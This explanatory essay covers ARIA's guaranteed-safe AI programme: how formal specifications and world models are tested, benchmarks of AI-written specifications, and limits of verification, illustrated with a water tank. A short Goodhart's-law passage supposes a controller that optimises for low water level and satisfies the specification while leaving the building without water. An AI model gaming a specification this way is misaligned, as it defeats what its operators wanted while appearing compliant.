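The simplest check uses examples with known answers and can be run before the program is written. The specification should accept the correct output and reject an altered one. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject the empty list, so this test exposes the loose version. For the tank, the examples are histories of the water level. The specification correctly accepts 7.9, 8.2 and 8.0 m and rejects a rise to 10.1 m. It also accepts a history that ends at 0 m, but testers will notice this only if they try such a case. AI models can propose many unusual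 cases, but a person still has to decide the right answer for each.

A related method tests whether the specification rejects programs known to be wrong. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), ChatGPT wrote faulty variants of a program, and a verifier checked each for violations of the specification. For the tank, an engineer could try a pump that never runs and a pump that always runs. The specification rejects the first, because the level could rise from 8 m to above 10 m in seven minutes, but accepts the second, which reveals the gap. A complete specification must reject every wrong program, but researchers can try only some of them, so a good score is only an estimate of completeness. The score is most informative when the faults resemble mistakes that people and AI models make.

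The variants also have to test the precondition. *Spec-Harness* (2026) measures preconditions and postconditions separately, which matters because a restrictive precondition can make a strong postcondition almost useless. A theorem that the tank never overflows if it starts below 1 m would be true, but it would not cover a tank that starts at 7 m.

Provers can help find contradictions. Suppose the engineer notices the problem of the empty tank and now requires the level to stay between 2 m and 10 m. In the world model, the tank can start at any level below 8 m, including 1 m, so no controller can satisfy the new specification. This mistake wastes time but does no harm, because no valid proof can exist. The engineer can fix it by assuming that the tank starts at 2 m or more.

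A contradiction among the assumptions is much more dangerous. If the model required the tank to start both below 8 m and at 8 m or higher, the theorem would apply to no tank, and every controller would satisfy it. To rule this out, a prover can show that at least one starting level and one inflow history satisfy all the assumptions. It can also show that some controller meets the specification and another violates it, so the specification is neither impossible nor trivial. The original tank specification passes all these checks. The controller that starts the pump at 8 m meets it, and a controller that never runs the pump violates it. But the checks cannot reveal that the operator also wanted some water in the tank.

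Another option is to write the specification twice and prove that the versions agree. *AuXSpec* (2026) pairs each logical postcondition with an executable one, a small program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Trying to prove them equivalent can reveal a slip in one but not a misunderstanding that both share. The 300 problems in its test set contained 14 specification errors. In 9 cases, the equivalence proof had succeeded despite the error, and only human review found it. Attempts at proof helped expose the other 5.

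Claimcheck, a free tool for Dafny, translates formal lemmas back into English. Its makers wanted to know whether a guarantee matches the one they had meant to give, according to their announcement, *New open tool*. One model translates the lemma without seeing the original requirement, and a different model then compares the English with the requirement, according to *claimcheck*, an entry in Socket's catalogue of software packages. Hiding the requirement is a sensible precaution, because a model that had read it might describe what the lemma ought to mean instead of what it does mean.

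Translated back into English, the tank's specification would read "the water level never exceeds 10 metres". If the requirement were "prevent overflow and keep enough water for the fire hoses", comparing the two would show that the specification omitted the second half. If the requirement were only "prevent overflow", the two would match and the always-running pump would pass. The translation can also hide small differences, such as whether a limit includes its end point, and definitions whose names do not fit their content.

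### How often AI-written specifications are faithful

The published success rates are low, partly because failed verification is hard to interpret. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to specify 164 short programming exercises in the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. Experts had also specified all the exercises, which took several person-weeks. Each exercise had about 756 examples with known correct outputs, and an AI prover had to show that the specification accepted each one. The specification also had to reject 10 wrong outputs, which the researchers produced by introducing faults into correct programs.

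The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed every check for 28.05% of the exercises, compared with 15.24% for GPT-5 and 14.63% for Claude 4.5 Opus. However, with Gemini as the prover, the experts' specifications passed the tests on correct outputs for only 30.49% of the exercises. The low scores therefore reflect the prover's limits as much as the quality of the specifications, and they do not show that Gemini wrote much worse specifications than the experts. Many of the weaker models' drafts failed earlier because they were not valid Rocq. Every specification that accepted all the correct outputs also passed the tests on wrong ones, which Yang and colleagues attribute partly to the simplicity of the exercises.

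A harder test is whether a model can specify what a program should do when the code it is given is wrong, which is when verification is most useful. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, collected 1,403 C programs people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each program with its requirement, without revealing whether the code was correct, and asked for a specification. A faithful specification should make the verifier reject the faulty code.

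Each of the three models wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs (24.25% to 26.02%). GPT-5.5's results for the 903 faulty programs were as follows.

| Result | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Faithful specification, code rejected | 235 |
| Code rejected, but for the wrong reason | 156 |
| Specification copied the code's mistake, code accepted | 27 |
| Specification too loose, code accepted | 6 |
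| Automatic tests could not classify the specification | 303 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 |

The 33 accepted programs are the most worrying for a gatekeeper, because each is faulty but has a valid proof. They make up about 4% of the total. Most were accepted because the model had adapted the specification to the code, so a programme should probably write the specification before any model sees the controller. The smaller models made such mistakes more than twice as often.

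The study probably understates what current models can do. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning mode, and the main test allowed only one attempt. Their automatic classification was also strict. In a sample of 50 of GPT-5.5's specifications, it classified 7 as faithful, while people judged 15 to be. On the other hand, contest problems are worded more precisely than most industrial requirements, and the programs averaged only 33 lines.

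Feedback from the verifier raised the share of faithful specifications from 24.95% to 29.49% across the three models. It helped the smaller models but did little for GPT-5.5, whose specifications became less accurate after the first round of corrections. This is understandable because a failed verification could mean that either the code or the specification is wrong, and the model has to guess which. An easier proof can also be less informative. For example, one correct program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 to count the cells in a diamond shape that the problem defined step by step. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied the formula into the specification and the proof succeeded at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote out the step-by-step definition, which was closer to what the problem asked, but the automatic provers could not complete the proof.

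On a subset of these programs, the researchers compared the formal method with HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons about the code in ordinary language. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt approved 87.5% of the correct programs and wrongly approved 6.4% of the faulty ones. At its best, the formal method approved about a third of the correct programs. HoarePrompt doesn't prove its judgements, so its errors would be harder to find afterwards.

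*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) describes a similar weakness in larger tasks. It found that AI agents proved individual claims well once experts had set the definitions and assumptions. Without experts, the agents sometimes weakened the theorem or changed the numerical meaning of the problem, which the paper calls specification drift. Results improved most when experts wrote down in advance what each object had to represent. This supports ARIA's plan to have people approve every change to a specification, but it also means that the experts' time limits how fast the work can go.

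### How well people find the mistakes

The gatekeeper workflow ultimately relies on people to read the specification, and one experiment suggests that they are bad at it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people sets of rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how something changes over time. The participants judged whether the rules would keep an agent safe in a simple capture-the-flag game while letting it complete its task. Their accuracy averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and guessing would give about 50%. Participants tended to say that a specification was valid, so they did much worse on the faulty ones, which are the ones an audit is meant to catch.

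Unfamiliar notation does not seem to explain the result, although some participants had no background in formal methods. Accuracy was about 45% whether people saw the rules as raw formulas, in wording closer to ordinary language, or as decision trees. Plainer wording may therefore not be enough to make a specification easy to audit. Siu and colleagues recommend improving presentation and training, and testing both before anyone claims that formal specifications are easy to understand.

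Experts with more time do better but still miss errors. Human reviewers found 12 of the 14 specification errors in *AuXSpec*. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal statements and reviewed them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited each file and found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations, which people confirmed and corrected. In 7 other cases, the published theorem itself was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. According to the same paper, contributors to FormalConjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, have made 511 corrections of this kind.

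These figures are probably optimistic for verified AI, because a theorem in a journal is far more precise than an operator's wishes. They still show that AI models can find errors that human reviewers missed. People had to confirm each finding, but checking a specific objection is easier than searching a whole file for a mistake that may not be there.

AI tools have had mixed results in helping people write specifications. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), ChatGPT did not improve students' overall performance in the B-method, a formal technique for developing software. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reported more encouraging results. Seven master's students completed 85.7% of their Dafny tasks with an AI tool. The tasks included tests that passed only if the specification was right, so a loose specification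 was not enough. Both studies involved students, and the second was very small.

Asking people about examples seems to work better than asking them to read formulas. Lahiri reports that in a study of TiCoder with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% when developers could approve or reject tests. They also found the work less demanding. But the programs were small benchmark tasks, and an example about a list of numbers takes seconds to judge. A simulated week on a power grid might be as hard to read as the formula.

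### How much a specification should cover

How much people have to check depends on how ambitious the specification is. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. At level 2, a black-box AI interprets rules in ordinary language. At level 3, people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are easy to formalise, like the limit on the tank. Level 4 specifications are logical at the top but use neural networks to recognise concepts such as "pedestrian". Level 5 specifications have parts that an AI writes and people audit, which is close to ARIA's plan. At level 6, people write comprehensive specifications by hand.

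A simple measure can stop working once an AI system optimises for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Water level is a good measure of whether a tank is in trouble as long as people run the pump normally, but a controller that optimises for a low level can satisfy the measure and still leave the building without water. More capable controllers need more accurate specifications, which strengthens the case for testing a specification beforehand with deliberately odd controllers.

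Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to keep the task manageable. A specification can be conservative, so that satisfying it is enough for safety even though it also forbids some harmless actions. It can also apply to the whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can require a car to keep a certain distance from every object around it, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Dalrymple and colleagues expect better AI models to make good specifications easier to produce by suggesting and criticising more of them. The Annals audits fit this expectation. The study of faulty C programs fits it less well, since the strongest model was hardly more faithful than the weaker ones.

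Because trust depends more on specifications as proof search scales up, Ammann wants ARIA's tools to help people express goals they have never put into words, as well as help auditors. The programme also funds work on who decides, including how groups with different attitudes to risk can deliberate or bargain over a limit. She would count a specification as successful if it were "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". No proof can establish that, and a perfectly accurate translation of one operator's wishes could still fall short if it ignored the people who live next to the tank.

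Critics doubt that people could check such a document. One objection to Dalrymple's original plan was that people judge formal statements poorly even when they are a few hundred lines long, and that a specification of what people want would be much longer. The critics would rather rely directly on people's informal judgement of whether a plan will turn out well.

Dalrymple replied that informal judgement is itself unreliable, because people disagree with each other and the same person may judge equivalent situations differently. He said he wanted a formal property, probably made up of many smaller ones, that would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep their previous standard of living. He was not trying to write down everything people value. He compared this approach to the law, which has reduced harm by drawing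 increasingly formal lines around what counts as definitely bad.

This is a good answer to the objection that the idea is too ambitious, because a list of prohibited disasters can be much shorter than a complete account of human values. It does less to show that people can read the list correctly. The comparison with law is also weak in one respect, because courts can interpret a badly drafted statute in light of its purpose, while a verifier applies the specification exactly as written.

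## How AI writes world models, and how accurate they are

A specification can refer only to things that the world model describes. The rule that the water must never rise above 10 m can be stated because the tank's model has a variable for the water level. If the operator also wants enough water for the fire hoses, somebody has to add the hoses to the model first. In the gatekeeper workflow, AI would do most of the work of writing the model, so the programme depends on how well AI can describe a real system.

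### What a world model contains

A world model keeps track of a state, which is everything about the system that matters for what happens next. In the first version of the tank, the state is the water level. If the pump takes four minutes to start, the state must also include the time since the controller switched it on, because two tanks at 8.2 m will behave differently if one pump is about to start and the other has just received the signal. The dynamics are the rules for how the state changes, including how it responds to the controller. Anything the rules don't determine, such as the inflow, is the model's uncertainty.

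In his thesis, Dalrymple allowed almost any kind of rule to count as dynamics, because he wanted models from different sciences to fit together. An epidemic lockdown changes electricity demand, for example, so a model of the epidemic should be able to feed a model of the power grid. Following the AI researcher Rich Sutton, he argued that the world's complexity is endless, so people should supply a mathematical language and leave the contents to whoever writes each model, rather than fix in advance the kinds of things a model can contain. ARIA has funded 22 theory projects to develop such languages.

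A world model's author also has to choose how much detail to include. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state can make verification easier but may make the predictions less accurate.

### Chance with and without known probabilities

The earlier limit of 1 in 59,049 on an overflow during a storm assumed that the level rises in any given minute with probability 0.1. In practice, somebody would have estimated that figure from a handful of storms. A more cautious model would allow any probability between 0.05 and 0.2. It would then contain a set of probability distributions instead of one, and the verifier would have to show that the specification holds for every distribution in the set.

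The worst case is 0.2. To cover it, replace the 9 in the earlier function with 4, which gives V(h) = 4^(2(h − 8)). Each rise then multiplies V by 4 and each fall divides it by 4. If the probability of a rise is p, the expected value of V after one minute is

p × 4V + (1 − p) × V/4 = (0.25 + 3.75p)V,

which is at most V whenever p is at most 0.2. One certificate therefore covers the whole range, even if the probability changes from minute to minute. At 10.5 m, V is 4⁵ = 1,024, so the chance of an overflow is at most 1 in 1,024. This misses Dalrymple's example limit of 1 in 10,000. Meeting that limit with a certificate of this kind would require p to stay below about 0.137, so the case for safety now depends on whether anyone can justify that figure.

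A modeller could instead assign probabilities to the possibilities, say even odds on 0.1 and 0.2. The limit on the chance of an overflow is then about 1 in 2,000. This limit is a fair summary of what the modeller believes, but it is only as reliable as the even odds. A world model can use probabilities where there is evidence for them and sets of possibilities elsewhere.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by listing what they might do, without saying how likely each action is. They think a model of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself be artificial general intelligence. The verifier must allow for every action on the list. A model that includes every possibility is easy to defend, but it may make the specification impossible to meet. In the tank example, a caretaker might be able to open a second inlet at any time. If that inlet adds another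 0.3 m a minute, the total inflow can reach 0.6 m a minute, which is more than the pump's 0.5 m, and no controller can meet the specification.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

| Level | World model | Who would write it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The training data and the system's design contain hidden assumptions about the world. | Nobody |
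| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot read | Nobody writes it; training produces it |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models with probabilities, which people test against models from the scientific literature | A powerful AI system |
| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, which human experts have fully audited | People for small systems, probably AI for large ones |
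| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | People in a few well-understood settings, otherwise AI |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. | Nobody |

A causal model describes what would happen if somebody intervened, as well as patterns in past records. The tank's records would show the pump running mostly when the level was high. A system that had learned only this pattern might treat the pump as the cause of the high level and recommend switching it off to prevent an overflow.

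A Level 1 simulator may predict well, but an auditor can't see why, or what it assumes about weather that wasn't in its data. At Level 2, people can at least ask whether the generator gives a reasonable probability to models that scientists already trust, such as the textbook equation for the tank. Experts must approve every part of a Level 3 model, so their time limits its size.

Few useful specifications can reach Level 5, which requires them to hold in every possible world. "The controller switches the pump on whenever its sensor reads 8 m or more" can meet this requirement because it concerns only the controller. "The tank never overflows" does not hold in a world where a river bursts its banks beside the tank.

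A powerful AI author therefore matters most at Levels 2 to 4, the levels ARIA's original plan aimed for. Dalrymple and colleagues place handmade models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. One system can also combine levels. In a building, for example, an engineer might hold the sensors to the strictest standard and accept a weaker model of the people who use it.

### Language models that write probabilistic programs

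In the most direct approach, a language model receives a description of the system and any available data, and writes a program that simulates the system with random choices. Given the site manual and a year of flow records, it might describe the tank like this:

- Each day is stormy with probability 0.05.
- On a stormy day, the inflow each minute is between 0.1 and 0.3 m. On other days it is between 0 and 0.1 m.
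- Each minute, the level rises by the inflow and falls by 0.5 m if the pump is running.

An engineer can run the program thousands of times to simulate thousands of possible years, then compare the results with records that the language model did not see. The engineer can also read each line and ask where the 0.05 came from. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable by default if the language model learned from human-written code. Otherwise, the developers could require that each program keep its meaning when translated into ordinary language and back.

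They think this approach could reach Level 2 or 3, and possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result. But reading the program is not enough to show that it predicts well. The program above would run without errors and look sensible to most readers even if storms were three times as common as it assumes.

### Bayesian inference over many theories

Another option is to learn the model from data, but many machine-learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in unfamiliar situations. To address this, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has served as the ARIA programme's scientific director, proposes keeping many candidate theories and assigning each theory T a probability given the data D, written P(T | D).

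Suppose there are two theories about the tank. One says that the inflow never exceeds 0.3 m a minute. The other says that it does so on 1% of days, when a blocked drain diverts rainwater into the tank. Before looking at any data, an engineer gives the first theory a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. After 100 days without a high inflow, the second theory has a probability of

(0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.08.

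After a year, the Bayesian method still gives a probability of about 1 in 160 that high inflows are possible, which is a lot if the agreed risk is 1 in 10,000. A method that kept only the best theory would now predict that high inflows never happen. One day of high inflow would rule out that theory.

Real systems have too many possible theories for anyone to calculate this exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe two ways of approximating it. The first uses a generative flow network, a neural network that builds theories piece by piece and learns to produce each one roughly in proportion to its probability. The second, sequential Monte Carlo, starts with a large collection of theories written as probabilistic programs. As each observation arrives, the algorithm gives more weight to the theories that predicted it well and drops those that predicted it badly. The two can work together,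 with the network suggesting theories for the collection and training on examples from it.

Both approximations improve with more computing power, and the network can keep learning after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues would also favour theories that translate into ordinary language and back with little loss, so that people can inspect them. They place the approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the resulting model passes further checks.

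The approach needs a lot of computing but not necessarily a general-purpose frontier model, so it might reduce a programme's dependence on the companies that own such models. Its weakness is that it can only choose among the theories on its list of candidates. If a neighbour sometimes fills the tank with a hose and no theory mentions hoses, no amount of data about rain will raise the probability of the right explanation. Letting a language model propose new theories would help, but the programme would then depend on a frontier model again.

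### Papers, records and event logs

Under ARIA's original plan, AI models would extract figures from the papers, spreadsheets, engineering drawings and measurements that experts already use, and build them into a set of linked probabilistic models. The AI models would also discuss each component with experts, or with each other, in threads like those programmers use to review code.

This works best where the knowledge exists but is scattered. For early applications, Dalrymple wanted areas where scientists already broadly agree on how things work, measurements are not too difficult, and small differences in starting conditions do not make predictions unreliable. The main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". He also wanted each area to have an existing method of prediction or control, so that researchers could measure whether the new models did better.

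Some methods for this extraction predate language models. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* describes process mining, which derives a model of a process automatically from data. For a warehouse, the input might be a log of when each order arrived, when staff packed it and when a van collected it. The output would be a diagram of the sequences in which these events can happen. A log cannot show steps that nobody recorded, which matters in a supply chain that depends on phone calls and spreadsheets.

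### Models derived from physical law

Tegmark and Omohundro favour starting from the laws of physics, which are extremely accurate in ordinary conditions. This approach takes those laws and a description of the system, and produces a simpler model with a proof that the simplification is sound, meaning that the model includes everything the detailed system can do.

The tank illustrates this, with its equation standing in for the laws of physics. An engineer could replace the exact level with three states: low (below 8 m), high (8 to 10 m) and overflow (above 10 m). With one reading a minute, a low tank can be low or high at the next reading, since 7.9 m can become 8.2 m. A high tank loses at least 0.2 m between readings, so it will also be low or high at the next one. The simplified model is sound if it allows all four transitions. If it left out the one from low to high, a proof that relied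 on it might miss something the real tank can do. None of the four leads to overflow, so the verifier can establish safety by examining three states instead of infinitely many levels.

For anything larger, the computation becomes enormous. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stacking approximate models, as scientists do when they treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each step would need its own proof, and the provers described earlier could supply some of them. The specification must also require the system to stay within the conditions under which the laws are known to be accurate.

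A world model built on perfect physics would still need measurements of how the world is arranged at the start. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on what human cells contain, and somebody has to measure that. The tank's inflow of 0.3 m a minute also has to be measured, because no law of physics fixes it.

### Tests against real software

Software is a good place to test AI-written models, because researchers can run the real system and check whether the model matches it. Many engineers write models of software in TLA+, a language in which the author lists the system's variables, their starting values and the actions that can change them. A program called TLC then explores every state the model can reach and reports any that breaks a stated rule.

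In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to write TLA+ models of eleven software systems, from a 213-line lock to ZooKeeper's 5,360-line leader-election code. Writing a model of a real system can take experts months or years. Each task specified which actions to include and which details to leave out. For the lock, an AI-written model gave each thread (a part of a program that runs alongside others) a state such as idle, spinning or locked. It also included the rule that only one thread can hold the lock at a time.

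The benchmark applies four automatic checks. The model must be valid TLA+, and it must run. If it runs, it must also agree with logs recorded while the real software was running and satisfy rules that the system is supposed to obey, such as the one about the lock. A second AI model matches the names in the TLA+ model to those in the logs so that the two can be compared.

The comparison with the logs shows when the model forbids something the real software did. This mistake matters most to a verified AI programme, because a proof based on the model would ignore a real possibility. The comparison does not catch a model that allows too much, since a model in which any thread could do anything would agree with every log. The fourth check helps with this, because such a model would let two threads hold the lock at once. Neither check catches the model's omission of a rare event that never occurred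 during recording, which is one reason why good agreement with the data does not prove that a model is accurate.

The best AI models of 2025 did well on small systems such as the lock but struggled with large ones such as Raft, a protocol that lets several computers keep identical records. However, according to *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (July 2026), the benchmark's current tasks are no longer hard enough to show the limits of an AI agent called Specula.

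The same study tested whether frontier models describe a system more faithfully in JavaScript, an ordinary programming language, than in a formal one, again by checking their specifications against logs of the running system. The choice of language mattered less than the contract, the terms that each specification had to satisfy. For ARIA, this suggests that stating clearly what a world model must cover may matter more than the mathematical language it is written in.

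Writing a model from a description alone is much harder. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari et al., 2026) collected 403 TLA+ specifications that had passed a complete check by TLC and asked AI models to write specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. The strongest model was correct 16% of the time, or 26% when also told which names to use. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All the models wrote valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, and their success fell sharply as the problems got harder.

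*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports similarly weak results for 25 open-weight models on 26 specifications. With the most successful of four prompting methods, 8.6% of the 650 attempts passed TLC. No attempts passed with the other three methods, but their failures included missing files and clashing directories, so they are weak evidence of the models' ability. Passing TLC is also a weaker test than agreeing with a running system.

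These benchmarks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the source material probably explains part of the gap. Source code specifies almost all of a program's behaviour, while a description leaves much of it open. An AI system modelling a power grid would be somewhere in between, because it would have operating records and could learn a great deal from engineers, but would have no source code to work from. Success on software is therefore encouraging evidence that AI can organise a complicated model and correct it against data, but weaker evidence that it can work out rules nobody has written down.

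### What ARIA's teams have modelled

ARIA's most detailed applied work concerns medicines. *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, by the start-up HASH, describes a project that ARIA funded in 2025. The team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. It built a library of the processes they described and, with the University of Oxford and other ARIA-funded groups, turned those processes into mathematical models.

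One proposed use is managing a vaccine shipment that is getting too warm. The world model would contain past and forecast temperatures for each stage of the journey, the alternative routes, how fast the vaccine degrades and the replacement stock available. An AI controller could reroute the shipment or pause it in cold storage, and the model would predict the consequences of each action. The specification would forbid, among other things, delivering a batch that had failed its quality assessment or taking stock from a more urgent destination.

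The interviews also show why documents and data may not be enough to write a world model. Planners told HASH that much of the reasoning behind their decisions exists only in their heads. They routinely correct their software by hand, such as when its forecasts are biased in certain markets or when figures from the Covid pandemic distort its predictions. An AI working only from the company's records would miss these corrections, so it would have to interview the planners too.

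HASH also created synthetic supply-chain data to support the modelling. Such data can show whether the software works, but not how accurately a model describes a real supply chain, because the people who created the data decided how the simulated supply chain behaves.

The programme builds many of its models as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places. In a warehouse model, a token might stand for a van, and the places might stand for the depot and the road. ARIA is investing in an extended version in which tokens carry data, events happen at random times, and quantities such as temperature change continuously. Researchers at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory developed this version in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by testing.

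In September 2026 the ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), a collection of the programme's working documents, included a worked example about a company that delivers liquid nitrogen. A customer's tank holds 54 units, and a sensor triggers an order when the level falls to 15. Even the simplest model shows a flaw in a different ordering rule, where the supplier sends more after the customer has used 8 units. Some nitrogen boils away unused, so the tank can run dry before the count reaches 8. The system then never places an order, and the customer's production line stops permanently.

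Later versions add time but make the less realistic assumption that journey times follow an exponential distribution, the usual choice for events that are equally likely at any moment. With an average journey of 6 hours, about 15% of tankers would arrive within an hour and about 2% would take more than a day. The fullest version instead uses a distribution with a sensible minimum journey time. It still assumes that customers use gas at a constant rate and that the weather does not affect how fast the gas boils off. A proof that no customer ever runs out would therefore not cover a heatwave or a sudden rise in demand.

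The example is a demonstration, not a forecast. Its makers exaggerated how often the supplier's plant breaks down, to about every 90 hours, so that breakdowns would be visible in the simulation. Another example in the ARIA SgAI Notebook tracks 19 pieces of data, such as brake wear and the driver's hours, for each of eight trucks. Its makers say that a real operator would have several depots, trucks of different ages and demand that changes with the season.

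Petrinaut, an open-source tool, lets people draw and simulate these nets, and HASH is studying how people and AI agents can write and audit models together. ARIA has cancelled the work that would have trained AI to build world models, but HASH is still investing in it. ARIA has also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, though the first projects will run to their scheduled end.

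## Why a world model cannot be checked as a proof can

The nitrogen-delivery model in ARIA's notebook assumes that customers use gas at a constant rate. As with the tank's inflow limit, a proof checker cannot establish whether this is true. It can check a proof against a theorem statement because both are formal objects and its files contain everything it needs. The assumption is about factories, so only evidence from the factories can support it.

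Engineers therefore separate verification, which shows that a system meets its specification relative to a world model, from validation, which gathers evidence that the model and the specification fit the real world. A little set notation shows how the two fit together. Let R be the set of water-level histories that the real tank can produce under its controller, M the set that the world model allows, and S the set that satisfies the specification. The tank is safe if every history in R is also in S. A verified AI programme argues for this as follows:

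M ⊆ S and R ⊆ M, therefore R ⊆ S.

A prover can establish M ⊆ S, and a checker can confirm it, because the model and the specification define M and S exactly. Nobody has a definition of R, which contains everything the tank can actually do, including things nobody has seen it do.

The best-known essay against guaranteed safe AI, Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs are about symbol systems and not about the world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the landing software, but the result covered only the program's internal logic, not the landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed and cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would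 cut a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that adding a world model does not solve the problem of safety, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. "You've just moved it around a bit," he says, and he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He is right that the problem moves, but moving it may still help, because an auditor can question a written limit of 0.3 m a minute more easily than an assumption hidden in a neural network.

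### Two models that fit the same records

Suppose a caretaker has run the tank's pump by hand for years and has never let the level rise above 6 m. Two engineers write models based on the records. In model A, the pump removes 0.5 m a minute at any level. In model B, it does the same until the level reaches 7.5 m, when water floods the motor and the pump fails permanently. Both models fit every record, because no record comes from above 6 m. The new controller waits until the level reaches 8 m before it starts the pump. The tank is safe if model A is right, but if model B is right, the pump never starts and the tank can overflow.

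More records of the same kind cannot settle the question. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)],

and the first ratio on the right is 1, because both models give the data D the same probability. If these are the only two candidates, an engineer who gave model B a 5% chance before seeing the records should still give it 5% after a century of them. To settle the matter, somebody has to look at where the motor is, or fill the tank to 7.6 m under supervision and see what happens.

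The new controller causes the tank to reach the untested levels. Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, so designers should assume that conditions will change after deployment. A controller that behaved exactly like the caretaker would keep the tank within the recorded levels, but there would be little reason to install it.

### The storm

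The inflow figure can be wrong in a simpler way. In the model, the inflow never exceeds 0.3 m a minute. If a storm raises it to 0.7 m a minute just after a reading slightly below 8 m, when the pump is off, the level rises to almost 8.7 m before the next reading. The controller then starts the pump, as it should, but the pump removes only 0.5 m a minute, so the level still rises by 0.2 m a minute and passes 10 m in the eighth minute of the storm.

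The proof is still valid during the flood, because its theorem covers only sequences of inflows between 0 and 0.3 m a minute, and the storm is not one of them. Running the checker again the next morning would give the same result. The prover, the checker and the controller all worked correctly, but the storm is a history in R that is missing from M.

### How much evidence a small risk needs

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model can be wrong and give a simple formula for the effect. Suppose that the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. If a proof shows that the system is safe relative to the model, then the system is safe in reality with probability at least

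(1 − e)ⁿ.

For the tank, a step is a minute, so a day has 1,440 steps. If e is 0.0001, the formula gives 0.9999¹⁴⁴⁰, or about 0.87. A model that is wrong in one minute out of 10,000 therefore leaves up to a 13% chance that the proof fails to cover some part of the day. To keep the day's risk near 0.0001, Dalrymple's example limit, e has to be about 0.0001 / 1,440, or 7 in 100 million.

A year of records is too short to show that the chance of a fault is as low as 7 in 100 million a minute. If the chance is e a minute, the chance of seeing no fault in N minutes is (1 − e)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when N × e is about 3. N minutes without a fault therefore give 95% confidence that e is at most about 3/N, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For 7 in 100 million, N has to be about 43 million minutes, or 82 years.

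Faster sensors do not shorten the wait. Taking a reading every second instead of every minute gives 60 times as many records, but it also divides each day into 60 times as many steps. Counting in days gives the same answer, since showing that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000 a day takes 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a fault. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the record, but the rainfall and drains around a tank are unlikely to stay the same for that long.

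The formula overestimates the risk, because a wrong model does not always lead to an accident. A one-minute storm would raise the level to 8.7 m at most, and the pump would soon bring it down. An engineer could count only storms that last eight minutes or more. These are rarer, which would lower the estimate, but there is also less evidence about them.

Redundancy can reduce the amount of evidence needed. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail together with probability at most 1/n². Suppose that either of two pumps, each with its own sensor, could keep the tank safe alone. Showing that each fails on at most 1 day in 100 takes about 300 days without a fault. If the failures are independent, the risk of both failing on the same day is then at most 1 in 10,000. But a power cut could stop both pumps at once. Independence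 is itself a claim about the world, and 300 days without a fault provide little evidence for it.

### What a more capable author can add

A more capable AI author would write a better model of the tank. It might read the site plan, notice that the motor sits low on the wall, and ask someone to check. It might know from other towns that drains block in autumn. It would also learn more from the same records, for example by spotting that the inflow had reached 0.29 m a minute several times in one wet week. But it could not choose between models A and B if the records and its background knowledge fitted both equally well. Somebody would have to take a measurement, whereas a better prover already has everything it needs in the theorem statement.

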